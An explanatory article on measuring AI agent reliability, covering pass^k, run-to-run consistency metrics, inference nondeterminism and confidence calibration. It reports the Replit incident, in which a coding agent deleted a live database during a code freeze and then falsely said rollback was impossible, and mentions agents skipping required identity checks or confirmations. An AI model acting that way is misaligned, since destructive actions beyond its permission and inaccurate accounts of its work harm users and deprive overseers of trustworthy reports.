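# Consistency, predictability and failure recovery in AI agents

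## AI agents, repeated runs and what reliability means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over many steps. The model itself only reads and produces text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. For example, the scaffold runs a database query that the model has written and returns the result to the model, repeating this cycle until the task ends. It also supplies the model's instructions, its memory of earlier steps and any rule for retrying after an error. Companies use agents to write software, help customers and prepare insurance approvals. The same agent can complete a task correctly on one attempt and fail on the next, even when nothing has changed. Research on agent reliability studies this variation and whether people can predict, contain or repair failures.

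For example, a customer might ask an airline's customer-service agent to refund a booking. The agent looks up the booking, checks it against the refund policy in its instructions, may ask the customer a question, and then issues or declines the refund. One complete attempt is a run. The run's trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent did and what its tools returned.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on this kind of work. Its airline half has a written policy, a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed. Any conversation that meets both conditions passes.

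### Why accuracy is not enough

The usual score for such a test is accuracy, the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. This average hides inconsistency between runs of the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's refund agent that receives the same request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and denies it twice. Whichever answer the policy requires, some customers get the wrong one while others in identical circumstances get the right one, and the airline may have to explain the difference in court.

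Suppose the airline tests two agents on ten kinds of request, and both average 60%. The steady agent always solves the same six and fails the other four. The erratic agent solves each of the ten 60% of the time. A single run of the test cannot distinguish them, although the erratic agent's score may differ from 60% by chance. Repeated runs can, and researchers summarise the results with two measures that look alike but have nearly opposite meanings.

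Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, and its standard source is *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k runs succeed. If a task has success probability p and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Both are averaged over tasks. For the steady agent, p is 1 on six tasks and 0 on four, so both metrics are 0.6 for any k. For the erratic agent, p is 0.6 on every task, so with five runs pass@k is 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 and pass^k is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08.

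| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Erratic agent | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Which agent is better depends on how the output is used. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests should choose the erratic agent, because generating five programs for each problem and keeping one that passes will solve almost every problem. The airline has no automatic test for a correct refund, and the first answer goes straight to the customer. It should choose the steady agent, because its staff can identify the four kinds of request the agent always gets wrong before launch and send those to a person. The agent then makes no mistakes on the remaining requests. Sorting requests this way doesn't help with the erratic agent, because it can fail on any kind.

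In practice nobody knows p, and testers have to estimate both measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. For a single task Yao and colleagues give

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

These give the fraction of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes (pass^k) or at least one success (pass@k). If the correct answer to the refund request was to approve it, three of the five runs succeeded. Five runs contain ten pairs, of which three have two successes and one has two failures, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. Putting the observed 60% into the formulas for a known p would instead give 0.36 and 0.84. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that this shortcut gives too low a figure for pass@k on average, and by the same mathematics it gives too high a figure for pass^k.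 The counting method also needs at least k runs of every task, which is one reason reliability costs more to measure than accuracy.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, had an accuracy of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. Its pass^8 would also have been 61% if it had either always passed or always failed each task, but only 2% if it had had the same 61% chance of passing every task on each run. The model is long out of date, but for any agent the gap between accuracy and pass^k shows how much of the failure is fixed and how much is chance.

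### Reliability in engineering and in agents

Engineers defined reliability decades before AI agents existed. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on software reliability, Lyu gives the classical definition: the probability that software operates without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. A failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. The period is usually a length of time, though Lyu allows other units, such as program runs. An operational profile describes the environment by listing the operations the software can perform and the probability of each.

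Pass^k partly resembles the classical definition of reliability, with runs in place of hours, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three parts of that definition are currently ill-defined for agents.

Failure is ambiguous because an agent can reach the right result by an unacceptable path. Suppose the airline agent issues a refund that the policy allows, but skips the identity check because the caller quoted a booking number. The caller was the real customer, so nobody lost anything, but an impostor who guessed a booking number would also have got the refund. τ-bench acknowledges this gap in its own scoring. A run can still count as a success if the agent changes a record without the confirmation the policy requires, as long as the final database is correct.

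Demand is open-ended, since customers can write anything and tools can return anything. If the steady agent receives five requests drawn at random from the ten kinds, the chance that all five go well is 0.6⁵, or 8%, the same as for the erratic agent. If it receives five copies of a request it can handle, the chance is 100%. A failure-free probability therefore means little without a stated mix of requests, and most agents don't have a fixed mix.

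Operating conditions also change. When the airline's database team renames a field, the booking software gets an update, or customers start phrasing their requests differently, last month's test results come from conditions that no longer exist.

Rabanser and colleagues do not conclude that the classical definition is wrong, only that agents are not ready for it. In its place they offer what they call a working operationalization, a set of behaviours that testers can measure now. They draw four dimensions from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car safety and similar fields:

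- Consistency is the degree to which an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness is the degree to which its performance holds up when conditions change, for example when a tool fails or a customer rephrases the request.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed or has succeeded.
- Safety, in a deliberately narrow sense, is how rarely an agent breaks its operating rules and how limited the harm is when it does.

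Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, three members of the group, tested agents along these lines. Their blog post *New Paper* names consistency and predictability as the biggest gaps.

Perfect accuracy would make it unnecessary to study reliability separately, because an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The steady and erratic agents show why reliability needs separate attention at 60% accuracy. The case for separate attention weakens as accuracy rises, and how accurate an agent must be before accuracy alone is enough depends on who, if anyone, checks the output before it takes effect.

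### When a person checks the output

The airline agent can draft a reply for an employee to approve, or it can issue a refund itself. Rabanser and colleagues call the first arrangement augmentation and the second automation. An employee can discard a bad draft in a minute, but a mistaken refund reaches the customer's account before anyone reviews it. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants as a form of augmentation, reading the code before using it.

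Rabanser and colleagues think that autonomous agents doing high-stakes work would need accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictable failure stopped mattering. At a thousand refund requests a day, 99% accuracy means ten wrong decisions a day, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means about one every hundred days. The range is the group's judgment, not a measured threshold, and the right figure surely differs between refunds and an industrial plant. Far more error is tolerable in agents that assist a person, and variation is even welcome in some uses, such as a writing assistant, which would be useless if it produced the same story every time. But this tolerance for error depends on the person catching the mistakes, and checking takes time that the agent was supposed to save.

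In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change without his permission, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters, and the same database was used for development and live data, so the agent had direct access to live records while it was experimenting.

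The agent then made a second error. When Lemkin most needed accurate information, it confidently told him that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked. SaaStr described the false statement as a lie. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead attributed it to the agent's lack of access to the proper internal documentation, TechTarget reported. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, so Lemkin could have looked it up too. Masad's explanation seems more likely, though no public evidence settles the question.

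Much of the account comes from Lemkin's posts and from text that the agent generated when he questioned it. That text includes a claim that the agent "panicked" at empty query results, which is weak evidence of the cause because the same agent had just generated a false account of the rollback. The deletion itself is not in doubt, because Masad confirmed it. One run also cannot show how often the agent would do the same thing again, which a consistency test would measure.

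Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation keeps live data out of the agent's reach, so it does not depend on the model behaving any better.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025, basing their main figures on 86 systems in production or pilot use. They recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and not everyone answered every question, so the percentages are a better guide to practice among fairly advanced teams than to the whole industry. When asked for their top development priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, and 17% chose compliance.

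Unreliable agents get into production mostly because people limit how far they run on their own. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took no more than about ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. Short runs are appealing because the chance of failure grows with each step. If each step went right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and no error were ever corrected, a five-step task would succeed 90% of the time, a ten-step task 82% and a fifty-step task 36%.

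Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had also fixed the order of the work in advance. One AI agent used in insurance always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and has freedom only within each stage. As a side effect, this approach restores some of what the classical definition requires, because a fixed workflow narrows the demand and a fixed set of tools specifies part of the environment.

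Teams also limit what agents can change. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems in read-only mode and writes bug reports for engineers. Other teams let an agent write only inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and run rule-based checks before any change goes live. People remain the main check on quality. Only 31 respondents described their evaluation methods, and 74% of them relied on human judgment. In several of the interviewed teams, the agent proposes an action and an expert approves it. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a set plan, and only in a sandbox with rigorous automated verification of the results.

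## How run-to-run consistency is measured and why runs differ

Pass^k falls when an agent is erratic, but it also falls when an agent is steadily bad at its job. To measure the variation separately, Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, meaning how far repeated runs of the same task end the same way. They run each task K times and record its observed success rate, written p̂ to distinguish it from the true success probability p. For each task they then calculate

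$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2,$$

and the agent's score is the average of this number over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Five runs cannot split evenly, so the lowest possible score for a task with five runs is 0.04. The airline agent that approved the same refund three times and denied it twice gets exactly that.

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
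|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate p̂ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Score before the 2026 correction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The square comes from the variance of pass/fail results, which is p̂(1 − p̂) and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)². Two independent runs of a task with success probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and (2p − 1)² is twice that probability minus one. A score of 0.36 therefore means two runs agree 68% of the time, and a score of 0 means they agree half the time.

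### A corrected formula and a remaining bias

The bottom row of the table shows the results of an earlier version of the formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the group publishes its scores, explains the mistake. The original formula divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, which is p̂(1 − p̂) for pass/fail results. But it calculated the variance of the runs as the sample variance, which is used to estimate the variance of a wider population and equals p̂(1 − p̂) multiplied by K/(K − 1). With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting it from 1 gave −0.25, which the code raised to 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded twice.

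Princeton describes the fix as a switch to the variance observed in the runs. That change alone would have made the ratio 1, so every mixed task would still have scored 0. The final formula also divides by 0.25, the largest possible variance for a pass/fail task. Four readers of the preprint found the error independently.

The old score was still meaningful, because it equalled the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed, but it was much stricter. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would average about 0.59 under the old formula and 0.71 under the new one, so scores from the preprint and the final paper are not comparable.

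The new formula has a smaller problem of its own, which is that few runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. The observed rate p̂ varies around the true p with variance p(1 − p)/K. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2\hat{p}-1)^2\big] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

For a task with a true success rate of 50%, the first term is 0 and the second is 1/K. The task should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs often split four to one and occasionally all have the same result. The average is 0.33 with three runs and 0.1 with ten.

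Testers can remove this bias by taking the share of pairs of runs that agree, doubling it and subtracting 1. A four-to-one split has six agreeing pairs out of ten and scores 0.2, while a three-to-two split has four and scores −0.2. A single task can score below 0, but the average over many coin-flip tasks is 0, as it should be.

The Princeton researchers deliberately used the uncorrected version, to describe the observed runs rather than estimate an underlying rate. This does little harm within one study. If C is an agent's true consistency and K is the number of runs, its expected score is C + (1 − C)/K, so agents with the same number of runs keep their order and only the gaps between them shrink. But fewer runs inflate the score more, so scores from a study that used three runs are not directly comparable with scores from one that used ten.

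### Consistency of path and cost

Two runs can reach the same outcome through different actions. Rabanser and colleagues measure how similar the actions are with trajectory consistency, which has two parts. The distributional part compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies match and 1 when the runs share no action types. The sequential part compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. The score for each part is 1 minus the average difference over all pairs of runs.

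Suppose a coding agent has to add input validation to a login form. In one run it reads a file, makes two edits and runs the tests. In another it reads the file, runs the tests and then makes the two edits. The mix of actions is identical, so distributional consistency is 1. Turning one order into the other takes two changes in a sequence of four, so sequential consistency is 0.5. The difference in order matters to a colleague who has to review the work or undo part of it.

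Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of tool calls. For each resource, the group divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. It then averages these ratios and converts the average x into a score of e^(−x). If five runs of a task cost 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cents, the ratio is about 0.14, which gives a score of 0.87. The calculation uses only successful runs, because a run that crashes early uses fewer resources only because it didn't finish the task.

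The scale penalizes even large differences only moderately. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words in which models read and write) and three tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. Those two runs alone would score about 0.40, a mediocre score for a fiftyfold difference in tokens. The group's overall consistency score weights outcome, trajectory and resource consistency equally, so outcome consistency alone is more useful to anyone worried about wrong refunds.

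### Hard cases for the concept

An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues intend this because they want to measure consistency separately from ability, and predictable failures are easier to manage, as the steady agent showed. But a high consistency score may then mean little more than that the test was hard.

This effect is large in data from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical work in 32 software applications. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that had each attempted 108 tasks three times. Among the 2,286 combinations of model and task with all three runs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed results. A mixed result scores 1/9 with three runs, so outcome consistency over the whole dataset is 0.80. Most of that comes from the combinations that failed every time, and without them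 outcome consistency falls to about 0.43.

Accuracy also limits how low consistency can go. An agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², because at a fixed average, lower consistency on some tasks requires higher consistency on others. At 60% accuracy, scores can range from 0.04 (the erratic agent described earlier) to 1 (the steady one). At 95% accuracy, the minimum is 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, which is roughly true at moderate accuracy but false when accuracy is very high.

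The formula also doesn't account for how an agent fails, which matters to someone trying to find the fault. The second benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions with short factual answers that usually require searching the web or reading files. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to one question scores 1, the same as if it had given the same wrong answer five times.

Consistency can be undesirable in a brainstorming tool, which is supposed to produce varied ideas. Rabanser and colleagues say that users can give consistency less weight in such cases, or none. However, only sameness of content and method is unwelcome. Outcome consistency is still desirable if the test of success is well chosen, because someone who wants ten fresh, usable ideas wants to get them every time.

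Two routes to the same correct result are harder to judge. The login-form agent may edit the visible form first or the server code first, and either order can be fine. An agent that can take several routes may also cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest treating trajectory consistency as a diagnostic, or excluding it, where flexibility is useful. Where rules govern the process, the route matters a great deal, but the average distance between routes is a poor measure of whether an agent followed the rules. If a refund agent skips the identity check in one run and a harmless second lookup in another, both omissions count equally, as a single deletion. Testing directly whether the identity check happened would be far more informative.

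### Why the same request gives different runs

The most familiar cause of variation is deliberate randomness. For each token of output, a language model computes the probability of every possible next token, and the software picks one based on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws at random according to the model's probabilities, and at zero it always takes the most probable token. In principle, the same request at temperature zero should produce the same output every time.

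Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove randomness from sampling. Reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer, did not let users set the temperature, so the group used their default settings. Some of the variation in those models' results may therefore come from sampling. The other models' results still varied between runs, partly because of arithmetic.

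Computers store most fractional numbers as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the sum is rounded. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token.

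*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a common explanation for the remaining variation is mostly wrong. That explanation is that a graphics processor runs thousands of calculations in parallel, and they might finish in a different order each time. But repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gives bit-for-bit identical results, and the calculations a model performs to produce text almost never depend on which part of the processor finishes first.

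The main cause is batching. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group changes with demand. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently for small and large groups because the fastest method depends on the size. The order of additions for the same request can therefore differ between quiet and busy times. The server would give the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but users can't control what others send. Fixing the seed that starts the random-number generator doesn't remove this variation because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls the sampling, not the arithmetic or the way the server groups requests.

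The numerical differences are tiny and usually don't change which token scores highest. When two tokens are nearly tied, however, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different text. Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

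In an agent, such a split can change an action. Suppose a near-tie leads the airline agent to search for a customer by surname in one run and by booking number in another. The surname search returns two people, so the agent asks the customer which one is right, a question that doesn't come up in the other run. Each tool result becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so a difference in one step changes the input to every later step.

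The agent's environment also varies between runs. The simulated customer in τ-bench may phrase the same complaint differently, or mention a detail in one run but not the next. GAIA agents browse the live web, where pages and search results change. Repeated runs on these two benchmarks therefore take place under only approximately identical conditions, and the consistency scores reflect the agent, server and environment together. This combination is what a customer experiences, but a developer cannot tell from the scores which part to fix.

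### What fixing the arithmetic can achieve

Thinking Machines also published kernels that remedy the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a much smaller model, the kernels increased the time to process 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

Over the following year, other developers worked to reduce this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced later the same month that SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, had adopted the approach. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, down from 62% in the original test. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which one request that needs repeatable output forces every request in its batch through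 the slower kernels and cuts the number of tokens per second by 56%. Its method generates text at full speed, checks it against a repeatable calculation and goes back when the two differ. This limits most of the slowdown to the requests that need repeatable output.

*CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster kernels but pads the work to a fixed shape, so that each request goes through the same arithmetic regardless of the other requests in its batch. In tests on three large models, it produced 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant method. Servers also split long prompts into pieces, reuse stored results from earlier requests and guess several tokens ahead. *Vosti* (2026) points out that any of these can change the result, so a guarantee has to cover the whole system, not just the kernels. In January 2026, *LLM-42* still described repeatable output as largely confined to debugging and verification.

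Repeatable arithmetic is useful for debugging because an engineer can replay a failed run and watch it fail again, but its value for reliability is easy to overestimate. Suppose the agent succeeds at the refund task about half the time, and the company makes the arithmetic, the tools and the test customer completely repeatable. Every run will now end the same way, so outcome consistency rises to 1, but the agent is no better at deciding refunds. The next customer will phrase the request a little differently, and that could change the outcome. To find out how real customers will fare, the company has to vary the wording as well as repeat the run.

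### Which differences between runs matter

Researchers can separate the model's variation from the environment's by keeping the environment fixed. Yagubyan (2026) did this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* with ten simulated tools, including a calendar, a contact list and an email inbox, that always return the same output for the same input. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, producing 1,140 traces (records of runs). The temperature was 1.0, a common default, so the results combine variation from deliberate sampling with variation from the numerical effects. The models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

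Agents mostly called the same tools in the same order. Similarity of tool order, calculated in nearly the same way as sequential trajectory consistency, averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. The arguments that agents passed to the tools varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 is less informative than it looks because the two scales differ. Argument consistency is the number of details that two calls share divided by the number of distinct details across both. If an agent sends two emails with the same recipient and subject but slightly different body text, the calls share two of four distinct details and score 0.5. When two runs call different tools at the same step, that step scores 0, so differences in tool choice also lower this measure.

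Vague instructions made runs less consistent. Argument consistency averaged 0.72 on clearly specified tasks but 0.52 on requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and similarity of tool order fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying the task does more for consistency than changing the model. That is plausible for the arguments passed to tools, where the models did not differ significantly, but they did differ in tool order, mainly because of Llama.

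Yagubyan also scored every run for correctness. When tool order was highly consistent for a given model and task, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less consistent. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan calls this variation benign. The scoring method weakens both findings. A correct run had to use the tools required for the task, so leaving one out made a run look both inconsistent and wrong. The checks on arguments were looser, covering only key details such as whether an email went to Alice and mentioned 3pm. A difficult task could also produce both varied tool use and more failures without either causing the other.

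Variation in the arguments an agent passes to its tools matters little when two runs word an email differently, but it can cause failures when the tools handle money. When Rabanser and colleagues checked τ-bench runs for broken rules, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Two runs can call the refund tool at the same point and differ only in the amount, and a single different digit can make one of them fail.

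Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and proposed watching those steps closely. But even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge.

### Do departures from the usual path cause failure?

Toolathlon tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls, which makes them better suited to studying how runs go wrong over time. Lee looked at the 515 combinations of model and task in which the model succeeded in at least one run and failed in at least one other. Comparing runs within each combination rules out the model's general ability and the task's difficulty as explanations for the difference.

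For each task, Lee identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. To avoid circularity, Lee excluded all runs by models from the same family as the model being examined. Lee calls this set of tools the canonical path, although it is unordered. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the canonical path divided by the number of distinct tools that appear in either. If the canonical path contains three tools and a run uses those three plus one more, the run's adherence is 0.75.

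Across the 488 combinations with enough data, adherence was on average 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. However, successful runs followed the usual set more closely than failed runs in only 59.8% of combinations.

The gap opened late in the runs. It was close to zero a tenth of the way through and 0.012 at the halfway point, too small to distinguish from chance. It reached 0.015 at three quarters, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.039 by the end. This analysis covered slightly fewer combinations. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, in which each departure makes the next more likely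 until the run fails, and presents it as a causal mechanism.

One example shows why this reading is appealing and also why it is weak. The model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from a structured data source. The three usual tools fetch data, write a file and declare the task finished. A successful run took six steps. A failed run made the same first five choices, then switched to a tool that fetches web pages, made another 32 unusual calls and ended without writing the file.

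The switch may have caused the failure. The agent may equally have misread something in the first five steps, and that misreading may have caused both the failure and the switch to other tools. The usual set also includes the tools for writing the result and declaring the task finished, so a run that never gets that far has lower adherence whatever went wrong earlier. This would make the gap widen towards the end, as it did.

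Lee argues for causation on the grounds that sampling randomness is unrelated to whether a run will succeed, so differences between runs work like a natural experiment. The randomness does separate runs fairly, but it does not isolate the effect of tool choice, because the same random draw also affects how the agent interprets a file, what details it passes to a tool and when it gives up. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both high adherence and success. The study therefore shows that adherence and success are associated within the same model and task. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different models, but it does not show that leaving the usual path causes failure.

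The late gap does not rule out early mistakes either. Adherence depends only on the names of tools, so opening the wrong file in the second step counts the same as opening the right one. Lee did find that the first tool mattered little. When runs of the same model and task began with different tools, those with the less common first tool succeeded 51.3% of the time. That result is compatible with the early differences Yagubyan found, because early differences need not affect the outcome.

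Lee also estimates that restarting the lowest-adherence third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This gain of 8.8 percentage points comes from a statistical model, and nobody restarted any runs. The model assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do, and that this would make them as likely to succeed as other runs with that level of adherence. Across all the mixed combinations, about 49% of runs succeeded, so without these assumptions, restarting might achieve only about half the estimated gain.

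Lee proposes an experiment that could settle the causal question. Toolathlon runs in a controlled environment that researchers can copy partway through a task. They could let one copy continue and steer the other back towards the usual tools, then compare how often each succeeds.

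## How predictability is measured

Stopping or restarting a bad run in time requires some sign that it is going badly. The agent's own confidence is an obvious candidate because it is easy to ask for. Rabanser and colleagues ask for it after the run ends. They give the model the full record of what it did and a list of things to consider, such as whether it ran into errors and whether the task was ambiguous, and tell it to reply with a single number from 0 to 100. By then the airline agent may already have issued a wrong refund, so the number cannot prevent the mistake, but staff can use it to decide which refunds to review.

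An agent's confidence can be informative in two ways, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have one without the other. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination means that the agent gives higher confidence to successes than to failures, whatever the absolute numbers.

### Scoring calibration and discrimination

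Suppose Agents A and B each handle 100 refund requests and get 70 right. Agent A states 70% confidence every time. Agent B states 95% on the requests it gets right and 30% on the ones it gets wrong. (The confidence figures come from an example by Rabanser and colleagues.)

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the runs into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more runs:

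$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

Here N is the number of runs, n_b is the number in bin b, and ȳ_b and c̄_b are that bin's success rate and average confidence. Agent A has one occupied bin, with 70% confidence and 70% success, so its ECE is 0. Agent B's confidence is 5 points too low on 70 runs and 30 points too high on the other 30, so its ECE is 0.125. At this base rate, Agent B's calibration is worse than Agent A's, although Rabanser and colleagues describe Agent B's as good.

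AUROC measures discrimination. Testers take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count how often the success had the higher confidence:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{succ}}\, n_{\text{fail}}} \sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0} \Big( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \Big)$$

The outcome y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and c is the stated confidence. The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Agent B gets all 2,100 pairs right and scores 1. Agent A ties on all of them and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

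Rabanser and colleagues describe their measure as equivalent to the standard one, but the formula they print leaves out the half-credit for ties. Under that formula, Agent A would score 0. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the standard version given here. Ties occurred in one of Hathidara's tests, where an agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks.

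The Brier score combines both properties. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

For Agent A, 70 runs contribute 0.3² each and 30 contribute 0.7² each, so the average, which is its Brier score, is 0.21. Agent B's score is about 0.03. The Princeton group reports one minus the Brier score so that higher is better, giving 0.79 for Agent A and 0.97 for Agent B.

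Because the Brier score squares the gap, an agent gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is p and the agent states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest only when c equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The absolute gap isn't proper. With a 70% chance of success, stating 70% gives an expected gap of 0.42 and stating 100% gives 0.30, so an agent trained on that measure would learn to exaggerate.

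Agent B is unrealistically good. Agent C also gets 70 of 100 requests right, but its confidence is only partly informative:

| Agent C's confidence | Requests | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |

It is perfectly calibrated, like Agent A, and it also ranks successes above failures more often than not.

| | ECE | AUROC | One minus Brier |
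|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Agent B | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Agent C | 0 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

ECE is the most fragile of the three measures because it depends on how testers draw the bins. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with an equal number of forecasts in each, whereas Hathidara used ten bins of equal width. The same forecasts can score differently under the two methods. Small samples also make calibration look worse than it is. If a bin holds ten forecasts of 70% from a perfectly calibrated agent, the observed success rate will still differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average, purely by chance.

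All of these measures also depend on a correct answer key. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence is scored as overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. On the remaining 26, predictability scores improved for almost all agents, and calibration improved most.

### Confidence thresholds and deferral

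Deferral means stopping, asking or handing the task to a person when failure looks likely. The simplest method is to set a confidence threshold, send out the agent's answers that meet it, and have an employee check the rest.

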